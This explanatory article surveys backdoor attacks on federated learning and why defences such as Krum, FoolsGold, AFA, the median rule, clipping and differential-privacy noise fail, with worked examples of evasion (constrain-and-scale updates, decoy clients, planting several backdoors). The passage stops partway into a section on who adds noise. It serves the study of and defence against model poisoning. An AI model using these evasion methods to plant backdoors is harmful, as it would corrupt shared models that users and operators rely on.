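# Why filtering suspicious updates or adding differential-privacy noise can fail against backdoors in federated learning

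## What is a backdoor in federated learning, and what can the server do about it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines these changes into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind. The photos people take and the words they type are good training data but private, and public text such as Wikipedia is very different from text messages.

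Federated learning depends on clients that nobody vets. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018; conference version August 2020), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that a single dishonest client can plant a backdoor in the shared model, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, found that limiting the length of updates and adding a little random noise weakened the attacks then known. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, then presented attacks that got past both measures.

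### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them. In round t of federated averaging, the standard algorithm:

1. The server picks n clients at random and sends each of them the current global model, Gₜ₋₁.
2. Each client i trains that model on its own data and so obtains a local model, Wᵢ.
3. The client sends back its update, uᵢ = Wᵢ − Gₜ₋₁, which lists the change in every parameter.
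4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the old global model.

With equally weighted clients the last step is

Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + (1/n) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

which comes to the same thing as averaging the n local models. (Some systems multiply the average by a server learning rate first; here that rate is 1.) The original algorithm of McMahan and colleagues weights each client by its share of the training examples. The trouble is that the server has only the client's word for how many examples it holds, and a malicious client can exaggerate. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, give every client the weight 1/n for this reason, as much of the research on backdoors does.

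Federated learning is designed so that the server never receives training examples, only model updates. The server therefore cannot look for mislabelled images or check that a client ran the prescribed training. Updates can still reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of all updates. This protects honest clients' privacy, but it also makes dishonest clients harder to detect, because the server can no longer compare one update with another.

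Most published defences need that comparison. Dao and colleagues assume a server that can see every individual update. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, a defence that combines filtering, clipping and noise, compare updates inside a secure multi-party computation to keep them private. Noise is easier to combine with secrecy because the server can add it to the sum of the updates. Enforcing a length limit on updates the server cannot see requires cryptographic proofs, and in 2019 Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem.

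Each client, such as a phone, holds the data of one user, and no single user is typical of all users. The data are therefore non-iid, meaning that they differ systematically from client to client instead of being independent draws from one common distribution. In the handwriting data that Sun and colleagues used, for example, 3,383 people each contributed roughly 100 digits in their own style. Because clients train on different data, their updates differ even when every client is honest.

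### What counts as a backdoor

Nguyen and colleagues define a backdoor by two conditions. Write f(G, x) for the output of the clean model G on an input x, and G′ for the model after the attack. Then

f(G′, x) = c for every x in the trigger set, where the attacker chooses c and c ≠ f(G, x);

f(G′, x) = f(G, x) for every other x.

The trigger set is the set of inputs that activate the backdoor. The second condition separates backdoors from untargeted attacks, which are meant only to make the model worse. A server can detect an untargeted attack from the drop in overall accuracy. A perfect backdoor doesn't change accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the defender usually doesn't know which other inputs to test.

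Some backdoors use an artificial trigger, which is a mark that the attacker adds to the input. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a white square in the corner of an image. Semantic backdoors use a feature that occurs naturally. For example, Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label cars with a racing stripe as birds. *Edge-case* backdoors, introduced by Wang and colleagues, use whole inputs that are rare but genuine. Their attack teaches the model to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.

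*XMAM* (2022) notes in its survey of attacks that an artificial trigger requires the attacker to alter the input both during training and when the model is used. A semantic backdoor does not require the second change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain billboard advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker does not control the cars' cameras, but a backdoor in the shared model would make every car that runs it misread every copy of that billboard.

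Rare inputs also help the attacker because hardly any honest clients have correctly labelled examples of them. Training on such examples can pull the model back towards the right answer. Sun and colleagues included this effect in experiments where the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. The backdoor became harder to plant as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50. Edge-case inputs mostly escape this correction. Formally, Wang and colleagues require each such input to have a probability of at most p under the ordinary data distribution, with p small but above zero. They exclude zero because inputs that never occur are easier to detect.

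### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

An attacker can poison the data or the model. In data poisoning, the malicious client changes its training data but still computes its update with the standard training procedure. For example, it might relabel pictures of 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80 km/h, an example Nguyen and colleagues cite. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the training procedure and can change the parameters before sending them.

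At first, model poisoning looked far more effective than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% success on the backdoor by manipulating updates, and 400 by poisoning data alone. Averaging with many honest clients seemed to dilute the effect of poisoned data. But Wang and colleagues found that data poisoning alone also worked with edge-case inputs. A defence that looks only for signs of tampering with the training procedure would not detect that attack.

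### Who the attacker is

In the usual threat model, the attacker fully controls a minority of clients, including their data, their training and the updates they send. The attacker does not control the server, which follows the protocol. Nguyen and colleagues express the limit on malicious clients as k < n/2, where k is the number of malicious clients and n is the total. Any defence that identifies abnormal updates by comparing them with the others needs some such limit, because a malicious majority would set the norm.

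An attacker who controls a minority of all clients has a share that varies from round to round. In the image experiments of Dao and colleagues, the attacker holds 10 of 100 clients and the server draws 10 per round, so on average one of the ten is malicious. Counting the possible draws shows that about a third of the rounds have no malicious client, and roughly 3 in 100,000 have a malicious majority. A filter that always discards somebody would discard only honest clients in the rounds with no malicious client.

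Researchers agree much less on what each side knows. Dao and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know how the server combines updates, while Nguyen and colleagues assume one who knows the defence completely. Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who also sees every honest update before sending a malicious one. They chose this pessimistic assumption because a defence that survives such an attacker should survive weaker ones. Dao and colleagues allow the server no clean data, arguing that such data would contradict federated learning's promise of privacy. Fenaux and colleagues allow the server a small clean set, which in their main example is 2,000 images, or 4% of the training data. Two papers can therefore report opposite results for the same defence and both be right about the attacker they assume.

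### Two measurements

An experiment needs two measurements, one for each condition a backdoor must meet. The attack success rate is the share of backdoor test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, count only test inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target, because a model without a backdoor would classify the others as the target anyway. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right.

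A server can easily improve either number at the expense of the other. As Fenaux and colleagues remark, it could remove any backdoor by resetting the model to random parameters, but the model would then be useless. Real defences can come close to this. Nguyen and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attack success rate was 81.9%, and main-task accuracy was 89.8%, against 92.2% without an attack. When the server took the median of each parameter instead of the average, the attack success rate fell to 0%, but main-task accuracy fell to 50.1%. On a word-prediction task with text from Reddit, the same median rule also stopped the attack and lowered main-task accuracy by less than one percentage point. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, did badly on both measures on CIFAR-10, with 100% attack success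 and 56.7% accuracy.

Accuracy and attack success should both be compared with a baseline. Word prediction is hard, and accuracy on Reddit was 22.7% with no attack and no defence, so 22% there is good. Attack success can also start above zero. Dao and colleagues tested triggers that the attacker optimises against the current model, and some fooled the classifier up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. Part of what looks like a backdoor in such a test is an ordinary weakness of the model, which the server can't remove by filtering or altering updates.

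The choice of test trigger also matters. In some attacks, several clients each train on one piece of a larger trigger. Lian and colleagues found that in the resulting models, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the full trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Testing only the full trigger misses the pieces that work on their own.

### Direction and length

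To compare updates, a server can write each one as a single list of numbers, one for every parameter. The network that Nguyen and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has about 2.7 million. Such a list is a vector, an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and it has a length and a direction. For an update u = (a₁, …, aₚ) the length is

‖u‖ = √(a₁² + … + aₚ²),

and the usual measure of the difference in direction between two updates u and v is the cosine distance,

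1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine distance is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

A server has reason to compare both the lengths and the directions of updates, because either comparison alone can miss a difference. In a model with two parameters, the updates (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of 0, meaning they point in the same direction, but their lengths are 5 and 10. The updates (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have length 5 but are at right angles to each other.

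Nguyen and colleagues apply the two measures slightly differently. They measure the angle between whole local models, and the length as the distance from a local model to the previous global model. All local models in a round start from the same global model, so their arrows share a large common part. Stretching an update therefore generally turns the arrow of the whole local model, even though the update's own direction stays the same.

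With this picture they sort malicious updates into three kinds:

- An update with an odd direction has an unremarkable length but points away from the honest majority. It tends to arise when the attacker uses a large share of poisoned data or trains for many passes over it.
- An update of excessive length points roughly where the honest ones do but is much longer. Averaging over 100 clients shrinks each contribution to a hundredth, and the extra length compensates for that. Late in training the honest updates are short, and one long update can then carry the global model almost all the way to the attacker's own. Bagdasaryan and colleagues named this model replacement.
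- An update close to the honest ones in both direction and length results when the attacker restrains the training so that the local model stays near honest models, or shrinks the update afterwards.

A malicious update kept small to avoid detection has less effect in one round. Attackers can compensate by using more clients and more rounds. *XMAM* describes colluding clients that embed a backdoor over several rounds without model replacement. Nguyen and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls both the angle and the length of an update can make a malicious model arbitrarily hard to detect.

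### Two families of defence

A filter tries to detect malicious updates by comparing the direction, length or some other statistic of all the updates. The server discards whole updates that look suspicious and averages the rest. Robust aggregation, such as the median rule above, is similar, but it limits the pull of unusual updates without necessarily discarding them. Filtering leaves the accepted updates unchanged, which is an advantage when it identifies the malicious ones correctly. But it relies on an assumption about what malicious updates look like, and when data are non-iid, honest updates can look that way too. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out edge-case attackers also removed honest clients with diverse data.

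The other family lets every update in and limits what any of them can do. The server scales down each update longer than a clipping bound S, and then adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise scale, to every parameter. Both steps come from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a computation reveals little about any one contributor. A randomised procedure M, for instance the training of a model, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single element, and for any set R of possible results,

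Pr[M(D₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ R] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ near zero, adding or removing one element can make any result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, so the guarantee is weak. The element can be one training record (sample-level privacy) or everything that one client holds (client-level privacy). Differential privacy is appealing as a defence because it limits how much any contributor, even a malicious one, can change the result, whatever its update looks like.

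Noise strong enough for a useful guarantee also disturbs the honest contributions. Sun and colleagues, who were not aiming for privacy, added only as much noise as they found sufficient to suppress the attacks in their experiments. They called this method "weak" differential privacy.

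## Which malicious updates does a filter miss, and why?

No measurement shows directly whether an update contains a backdoor, so a filter has to use a proxy, a measurable property that its designers expect to differ between malicious and honest updates. Some filters flag long updates, some discard updates that lie far from the rest, and one well-known defence flags updates that are too similar to each other. Each proxy works for some attacks and some kinds of data. When a proxy fails, malicious updates get through, and the server may discard honest ones instead.

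### A limit on length

The simplest filter discards every update longer than some limit S. This stops model replacement, which depends on one very long update. Sun and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who knows S can always keep updates within it. The filter then discards none of the malicious updates and does no more than clipping would.

The server also has to choose S, which is hard because honest updates vary a lot in length. In the handwriting experiments of Sun and colleagues, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2020) reports lengths of about 6 on clothing images and 1.5 to 2 on handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues found on three datasets that honest updates also get shorter in later rounds. A limit loose enough for the first rounds lets the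 attacker send updates much longer than honest ones in the last rounds, when a long update does most damage.

### Krum and the nearest neighbours

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum to tolerate "Byzantine" participants, which are computers that may fail in any way. They first proved that a weighted average can't tolerate even one such participant if every weight is non-zero, because a malicious client that knows the other updates can choose its own to make the average anything it likes.

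Two malicious clients can together defeat a server that selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. One sends an update so remote that it pulls the average of all updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends an update exactly at that average. The server selects the second update because the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to them.

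Krum avoids this by ignoring remote updates. The server assumes that at most k of the n updates are malicious. For each update uᵢ it finds the n − k − 2 nearest other updates uⱼ and computes the score

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²,

where the sum runs over those neighbours only. The server applies the update with the lowest score to the global model and drops all the others. The method requires 2k + 2 < n, so with ten clients it tolerates at most three malicious ones.

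Whether Krum rejects a malicious update can depend on how spread out the honest updates are. Suppose a model has one parameter and seven clients, two of them malicious. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. If the honest updates are 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9, and both malicious clients send 14, each malicious update scores 0 + 25 + 30.25 = 55.25. The honest update at 8 scores 1.5, so Krum selects an honest update. If the honest updates are instead 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16, their average is still 8, but each malicious update now scores 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. The lowest honest score is 24, so Krum selects 14.

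The formal guarantee from Blanchard and colleagues also depends on honest updates being similar. It assumes that they are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, the direction in which the model's error changes fastest, and that they lie close to that gradient. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from an honest update to the gradient must be less than about a fifth of the gradient's length. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the limit falls to about one thirty-sixth. Clients can reduce random variation by computing each update on more examples, but this doesn't remove the systematic differences between non-iid datasets.

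Later work dropped the assumption about the distribution. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) studies a slightly modified Krum and proves a bound for any set of updates. The squared distance between the selected update and the honest average is at most

6 · (1 + k/(n − 2k))

times the honest updates' own mean squared distance from that average. With 100 clients this factor is 8 for 20 malicious clients, 18 for 40 and 153 for 49. In terms of plain distance, the selected update may lie up to 2.8, 4.2 or 12 times the honest spread away from the honest average. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) bounds Krum's lowest score in a similar way: it is at most twice the sum of squared distances between the honest updates and their average, provided the server doesn't underestimate the number of malicious clients. Both bounds loosen as honest updates spread out,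 so non-iid data give the attacker more room.

Even a tight bound would not rule out a backdoor, because it limits only how far the selected update lies from the honest average, and an attacker can use all of that distance for the backdoor. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) tested Krum with ten clients, one of them malicious. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds, compared with about 4 expected from random selection. The attack met its goal, and the global model still performed well on ordinary inputs. Krum also made one part of the attack easier. Because the server applies a single update without averaging, the attacker had to scale up the malicious update only by a factor of 2, much less than the number of clients.

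A variant called Multi-Krum discards the k updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) tested it on clients with very different data and gave it the exact number of malicious clients, which a real server would not know. Multi-Krum still did badly because it discarded honest updates, which resembled each other less than the malicious ones did.

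### FoolsGold and the clients that agree too much

Fung and colleagues turned this observation into FoolsGold, a defence against attackers who join the training under many false identities, known as sybils. Their opening experiment shows why extra identities help an attacker. Each of ten honest clients held images of a different digit, and malicious clients held images of ones labelled as sevens. With one malicious client, the final model classified 35.9% of ones as sevens, and with two, it classified 96.2% that way. Only one honest client held correctly labelled images of ones, so two malicious clients outweighed it.

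FoolsGold gives each client a weight between 0 and 1:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far. Updates from a single round vary with the examples a client happened to draw, and the sum shows more clearly where the client is heading.
2. It computes the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between the sums of every pair of clients, counting mainly the parameters that matter most to the model's output. It notes each client's highest similarity to any other.
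3. It lowers the similarity score of a client that resembles a suspicious client but is less suspicious itself. This protects honest clients that happen to point the same way as an attacker.
4. The weight is 1 minus the highest remaining similarity, rescaled so that the largest weight is 1.
5. A final formula pushes weights towards the extremes. With the setting that Fung and colleagues used, a client at about 0.62 or above counts fully and one at about 0.38 or below counts for nothing.

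(Their main experiments left out the history and the choice of parameters, which they tested separately.)

FoolsGold doesn't need an honest majority, which is unusual. In one test, it prevented an attack by 990 malicious clients pursuing the same goal, with only ten honest clients present. More malicious clients give the server more similar updates to detect. FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, which has no accomplice to resemble. On a set of network-intrusion records with one attacker, it wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding.

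The rule also depends on honest clients differing from each other. Fung and colleagues tested this by giving all clients overlapping data, and attack success still stayed below 1% because random variation kept honest updates apart. Ozdayi and colleagues got the opposite result on clothing images spread evenly over the clients. FoolsGold gave every client nearly the same weight, and the backdoor worked on every test input. The two groups used different attacks and models, so both results may well be right, but the defence clearly can't rely on random variation alone. Colluding clients can also hide their similarity. Fung and colleagues discuss attackers who add different disturbances to their updates, chosen to cancel out when the updates are summed. They say attackers generally face a trade-off, because making malicious updates less alike also makes them less focused on the backdoor.

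### Two groups, or distance from the average

*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) describes Auror, a 2016 defence in which the server picks out informative parameters, uses them to cluster the updates into two groups, and builds the global model from the larger group alone. This assumes that some updates are malicious and that they form a group of their own. Because the method produces two groups in every round, the server discards the honest updates in the smaller group even when all clients are honest.

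DifFense, Kim and colleagues' own defence, avoids part of this problem. It also forms two groups, but then tests whether the gap between them is large compared with the spread inside the majority, and excludes no one if it isn't.

Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) compares every client with the average instead. Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, set out these steps:

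1. The server averages the local models, weighting each client by its number of training examples and by an estimate of its reliability.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each local model and that average.
3. It takes the mean, the median and the standard deviation of these similarities. If the mean is below the median, it discards every client whose similarity is lower than the median minus ξ standard deviations, where ξ sets how strict the test is. Otherwise it discards every client whose similarity is higher than the median plus ξ standard deviations.
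4. It repeats the procedure on the remaining clients with a larger ξ until it finds nobody to discard.

A client that sends very large parameters pulls the average towards itself and ends up closer to it than the honest clients are. This is the reason for discarding the clients most similar to the average.

AFA assumes that most clients are honest, which guarantees only that the median similarity lies within the range of honest clients' values. The median can still belong to a malicious client whose value falls within that range, although Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that it must belong to an honest one. A malicious model passes both tests if it resembles the average about as much as honest models do.

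The server also remembers its verdicts. It estimates a client's reliability as

(a + good rounds) / (a + b + all rounds),

where a and b are starting values, equal at first so that everyone begins at 0.5. When the server is more than 95% sure that a client's true reliability is below one half, it never selects that client again. If a and b are both 2, five rejections in a row are enough. Blocking saves communication, but it also makes mistakes permanent. Muñoz-González and colleagues list clients whose data differ from the majority's among those that the lower test should catch. With non-iid data, many honest clients fit that description.

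### The median and the robust learning rate

Two other defences keep every client and limit how much each can change any single parameter. One, the median rule, takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. As long as malicious clients are a minority, the result lies within the range of honest values, however extreme the malicious values are. But an attacker can submit values inside that range, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the server may then adopt them.

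The median may also represent clients poorly when their data is non-iid. Suppose two of five honest clients have pictures of a rare object, and their updates would raise a parameter by 5, while the other three leave it unchanged. The average change is 2, but the median change is 0, so the model learns nothing from those two clients on that parameter.

The robust learning rate of Ozdayi and colleagues works by voting. They conjecture that malicious and honest updates must point in opposite directions on at least some parameters, because they aim at different models. For each parameter the server counts every positive change as +1 and every negative change as −1, and adds these signs up. It then uses the learning rate

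+η if the sum is at least θ or at most −θ,

−η otherwise,

where η is the server's normal learning rate and θ is a threshold. With ten clients and θ = 4, a vote of eight to two gives a sum of 6, and the parameter moves as the average says. A vote of six to four gives 2, and the server moves the parameter in the *opposite* direction. On a contested parameter the aim is to move away from the value that the attacker wants.

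Ozdayi and colleagues tested the robust learning rate on clothing images spread evenly over the clients. A tenth of the clients were malicious and trained the model to label sandals marked with a small plus sign as sneakers. Attack success was 100% with plain averaging, FoolsGold or the median, and accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 93.4%. The robust learning rate reduced attack success to 0% at 92.9% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for a model trained without an attack. On CIFAR-10, with 4 malicious clients out of 40, it lowered attack success from 88.6% to 9.0% and accuracy from 79.4% to 77.5%. Even without an attack, 6.6% of test inputs got the attacker's chosen output, so little of the backdoor remained.

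These are good results, but they depend on honest clients agreeing on which way to move most parameters. If clients split six to four on a parameter because their data differ, the server moves it against the majority, even with no attacker. The convergence proof requires each parameter to have less than a one-in-four chance of missing the threshold. The method also slowed training in Ozdayi and colleagues' own experiments, so they suggest switching it on only when the model has almost finished learning.

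The threshold is also hard to set. It must be higher than the number of malicious clients in the round, or those clients could decide a vote whenever the honest votes cancel out. In the handwriting experiment, the server drew about 34 of 3,383 clients per round, a tenth of all clients were malicious, and the threshold θ was 7. By the binomial distribution, roughly one round in twenty would contain seven or more malicious clients.

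### One attack against five defences

Nguyen and colleagues compared four filters and the median against constrain-and-scale, an attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed to evade filters. The attacker constrains training so that the malicious model stays close to honest ones, then scales the result. The tests covered word prediction on Reddit, image classification on CIFAR-10 and intrusion detection in traffic from smart-home devices (IoT-Traffic), where the attacker wanted malware traffic to pass as normal. All values are percentages.

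| Defence | Attack success: Reddit | Attack success: CIFAR-10 | Attack success: IoT-Traffic | Accuracy: Reddit | Accuracy: CIFAR-10 | Accuracy: IoT-Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | – | 22.7 | 92.2 | 100.0 |
| No defence | 100.0 | 81.9 | 100.0 | 22.6 | 89.8 | 100.0 |
| Krum | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 9.6 | 56.7 | 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 52.3 | 99.2 |
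| Auror | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 22.5 | 26.1 | 96.6 |
| AFA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 22.4 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Median | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 50.1 | 87.7 |

Krum and Auror did not stop the attack on any dataset. FoolsGold stopped it only on Reddit, and AFA stopped it only on CIFAR-10. The median stopped it on every dataset but nearly halved accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In all three of the paper's tests, the update Krum kept was malicious. Auror discarded only honest updates. FoolsGold on Reddit and AFA on CIFAR-10 separated malicious from honest updates perfectly, but the same rule could be useless on another dataset.

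The exact figures warrant caution because Nguyen and colleagues were presenting their own defence and reimplemented the rival ones themselves. They write that AFA ignores the size of clients' datasets, but the original algorithm weights clients by it, so their version may differ. Their result for the median also differs from that of Ozdayi and colleagues, who found that it preserved accuracy and left the backdoor fully working. One likely reason is that the malicious clients in Ozdayi and colleagues' study only poisoned their data, while constrain-and-scale also enlarges the update, and a median removes enlarged values more reliably than moderate ones. This difference in attack doesn't explain why accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 but not on the clothing images.

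On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more often with Krum, FoolsGold or Auror than with no defence. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the honest updates that these defences remove. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and a filter discards 40 of the 80 honest updates and none of the malicious ones. Malicious updates then make up 20 of the remaining 60, so their share of the average rises from 20% to 33%.

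### Malicious updates close to the honest ones

Filters work against large deviations. A length limit stops model replacement, and FoolsGold defended against 990 identical attackers. To pass a filter, attackers must therefore make smaller deviations, which generally weakens the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues rely on this tradeoff in FLAME, whose filter aims to remove only the malicious updates with the greatest effect and leaves the rest to clipping and noise.

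But a weaker update can still be strong enough to plant the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues tested their own filter, without the clipping and noise, on smart-home traffic with 80 malicious clients among 200. When malicious clients all use the same proportion of poisoned data, a gap tends to separate their models from the honest ones, and a clustering method can find it. Here the proportion varied from client to client, which filled the gap. Every update the filter discarded was honest, and only about a third of those it accepted were, so it must have discarded updates from roughly 80 of the 120 honest clients. The malicious share rose from 40% to about 67%, and the attack success rate was 100%.

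Making a filter stricter doesn't help when malicious updates lie inside the range of honest ones, because any threshold that excludes the malicious updates also excludes honest clients. Noise that clients add for privacy can widen the range of honest updates.

### Several backdoors, and decoys

Methods like Auror fix the number of groups in advance, which an attacker can exploit. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which some malicious clients plant a backdoor while others send random models as decoys. They sorted the models with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. With two centres, the decoys differed so much from the other models that they formed one group, and the backdoored models shared the other with the honest ones. A server that keeps the larger group would discard the decoys and accept the backdoor.

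A filter that sorts updates into a limited number of groups can also miss backdoors when an attacker plants several at once. If the filter allows c groups and the attacker plants c different backdoors, there are c + 1 kinds of update, counting the honest ones, so at least two kinds must share a group. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a backdoor is then likely to end up among the honest updates. Counting alone does not prove this, because the two kinds that share a group could both be malicious, but the server cannot ensure that they are.

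AFA's repeated passes partly solve this problem. Once a pass has removed the decoys, the next one compares the remaining clients with a new average that the decoys no longer distort. But each pass also increases ξ, so the test is more lenient on the subtler updates that remain. FLAME clusters updates without fixing the number of groups in advance. It accepts one group, which must contain more than half of the clients, and treats everything outside it as suspect.

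### Honest clients that look abnormal

Non-iid data affect the filters in contradictory ways. Krum and AFA distrust clients that are unusual, so they need honest clients to be alike. FoolsGold distrusts clients that are alike, so it needs honest clients to be unusual. This fits the results in the table. On Reddit each client holds the comments of one real user, and FoolsGold succeeded. On CIFAR-10 each client received a random set of images, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and AFA succeeded. (Elsewhere the same paper describes its CIFAR-10 data as non-iid and says that AFA assumes non-iid data, so its account is not consistent.)

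A server could choose the right filter if it knew how its clients' data differed, but federated learning doesn't give it access to those data. It could try to infer the differences from the updates, but these include the attacker's. Some clients may also hold nearly identical data while others hold data unlike anyone else's, and neither kind of filter suits that mixture.

Filtering mainly harms clients with rare data. Discarding their updates makes the model worse on their inputs. It can also help an attacker who uses edge-case inputs, because these clients may be the only ones whose correctly labelled examples would have weakened the backdoor.

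### A malicious majority in a single round

Krum, Auror, AFA and the median all need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones in each round, and an honest majority in the whole population doesn't ensure this. If a server draws ten clients per round from a large population that is 20% malicious, six or more of the ten will be malicious in about 0.6% of rounds. This rises to 4.7% of rounds if 30% of the population is malicious, and 17% if 40% is. Krum requires more than a bare majority. It tolerates at most three malicious clients out of ten, and about 12% of rounds exceed that number when 20% of the population is malicious.

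Rounds with a malicious majority are much rarer when each round samples more clients. Sun and colleagues expect real systems on phones to have ten million clients or more and to draw between 100 and 1,000 per round. If 40% of clients are malicious and 100 are drawn per round, malicious clients form a majority in fewer than 2% of rounds. If 20% are malicious, this practically never happens. The danger is greatest for experiments and systems that sample few clients per round.

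When malicious clients form the majority, a filter that treats the majority as honest favors malicious updates over honest ones. Nguyen and colleagues varied the malicious share from 25% to 60% and found that FLAME worked only below 50%. Above that, most of the models it accepted were malicious. Later rounds with an honest majority may undo part of the damage. FoolsGold can work even with a malicious majority, but only if the malicious clients' updates resemble each other.

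### Updates the server cannot see

All of these rules need information about individual clients. Krum uses the distance between every pair of updates, FoolsGold uses a history for each client, and AFA compares each client's update with the average. The server must sort individual values to find a median. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot compute any of these quantities. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes a system without secure aggregation.

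A server can regain some of this information by changing the protocol. In the private version of FLAME, each client splits its model into two parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each of two servers. The servers jointly compare the clients' models without either seeing a complete model. This protects clients only if the servers do not collude.

DifFense's server compares the local models' predictions on images instead of inspecting their parameters. It adjusts the images step by step to make the predictions differ as much as possible. Kim and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 4% and no missed attackers. However, the server needs a few validation images and must be able to run each client's model separately, which ordinary secure aggregation does not allow.

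The robust learning rate is easier to use with secret updates than the others, because it needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs. Secure aggregation could in principle provide both sums. The server would still need proof that each client had cast only one vote on each parameter, because a client could otherwise enter a vote of 50 in the hidden sum and count as fifty clients.

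## How does noise weaken a backdoor, and how far does the guarantee reach?

Unlike a filter, clipping and noise treat every update the same way, so an attacker gains little by imitating honest clients. But part of every malicious update still reaches the global model, so the defence works only if that part is too small to do much damage.

### Clip, average, add noise

In each round the server first scales down every update u that is longer than the clipping bound S:

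clip(u, S) = u · min(1, S/‖u‖).

With S = 5, the update (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). Updates of length 5 or less stay as they are. The server then averages the clipped updates and adds noise:

Gₜ = Gₜ₋₁ + (1/n) · (clip(u₁, S) + … + clip(uₙ, S)) + z,

where z is the Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every parameter.

Even without noise, clipping limits how far a client can move the global model in one round. If each update is clipped to norm S, k malicious clients among n can shift the average by at most kS/n. With S = 3 and 30 clients per round, one of the settings that Sun and colleagues tested, a single client can move the model by at most 0.1. This prevents an attacker from replacing the whole model in one round. But clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so the attacker can push the same way again in later rounds.

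A small shift in the model may also be enough to create a backdoor. Wang and colleagues prove that if slight changes to an input can fool a model, then a backdoored version exists within a bounded distance of that model, and the bound shrinks as the changes get smaller. The proof applies to simple fully connected networks in which one layer has at least as many units as there are examples, a condition that few real networks meet. It gives some reason to doubt that any workable S excludes all backdoors.

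Noise slightly changes every parameter, including those that carry the backdoor. This also harms the main task, but honest clients repair that damage in later rounds by training on ordinary data. Usually only the attacker repairs the backdoor, which probably explains why a little noise can weaken a backdoor that survives clipping.

A privacy guarantee requires much stronger noise, because the noise has to hide any single client's contribution. In a network with 2.7 million parameters, noise with σ = 0.001 has a total length of about 1.6, but it typically moves the model by only 0.001 along any one direction fixed in advance. A malicious client can move the model by S/n in a direction of its choice, so σ must be roughly comparable to S/n for the noise to hide that movement.

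Weak differential privacy can fall far short of this. In the experiment of Sun and colleagues with S = 5 and 30 clients, one client could shift the average by up to 0.17. They give σ = 0.025 in their figure, which is only 15% of that shift. But they call 0.025 the variance in their text, which would make σ about 0.16, nearly as large as the shift. Anyone reproducing the result has to guess between two noise levels that differ by a factor of six.

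### Who adds the noise

Either the server or the clients can add the noise. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) compared the two arrangements in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*.

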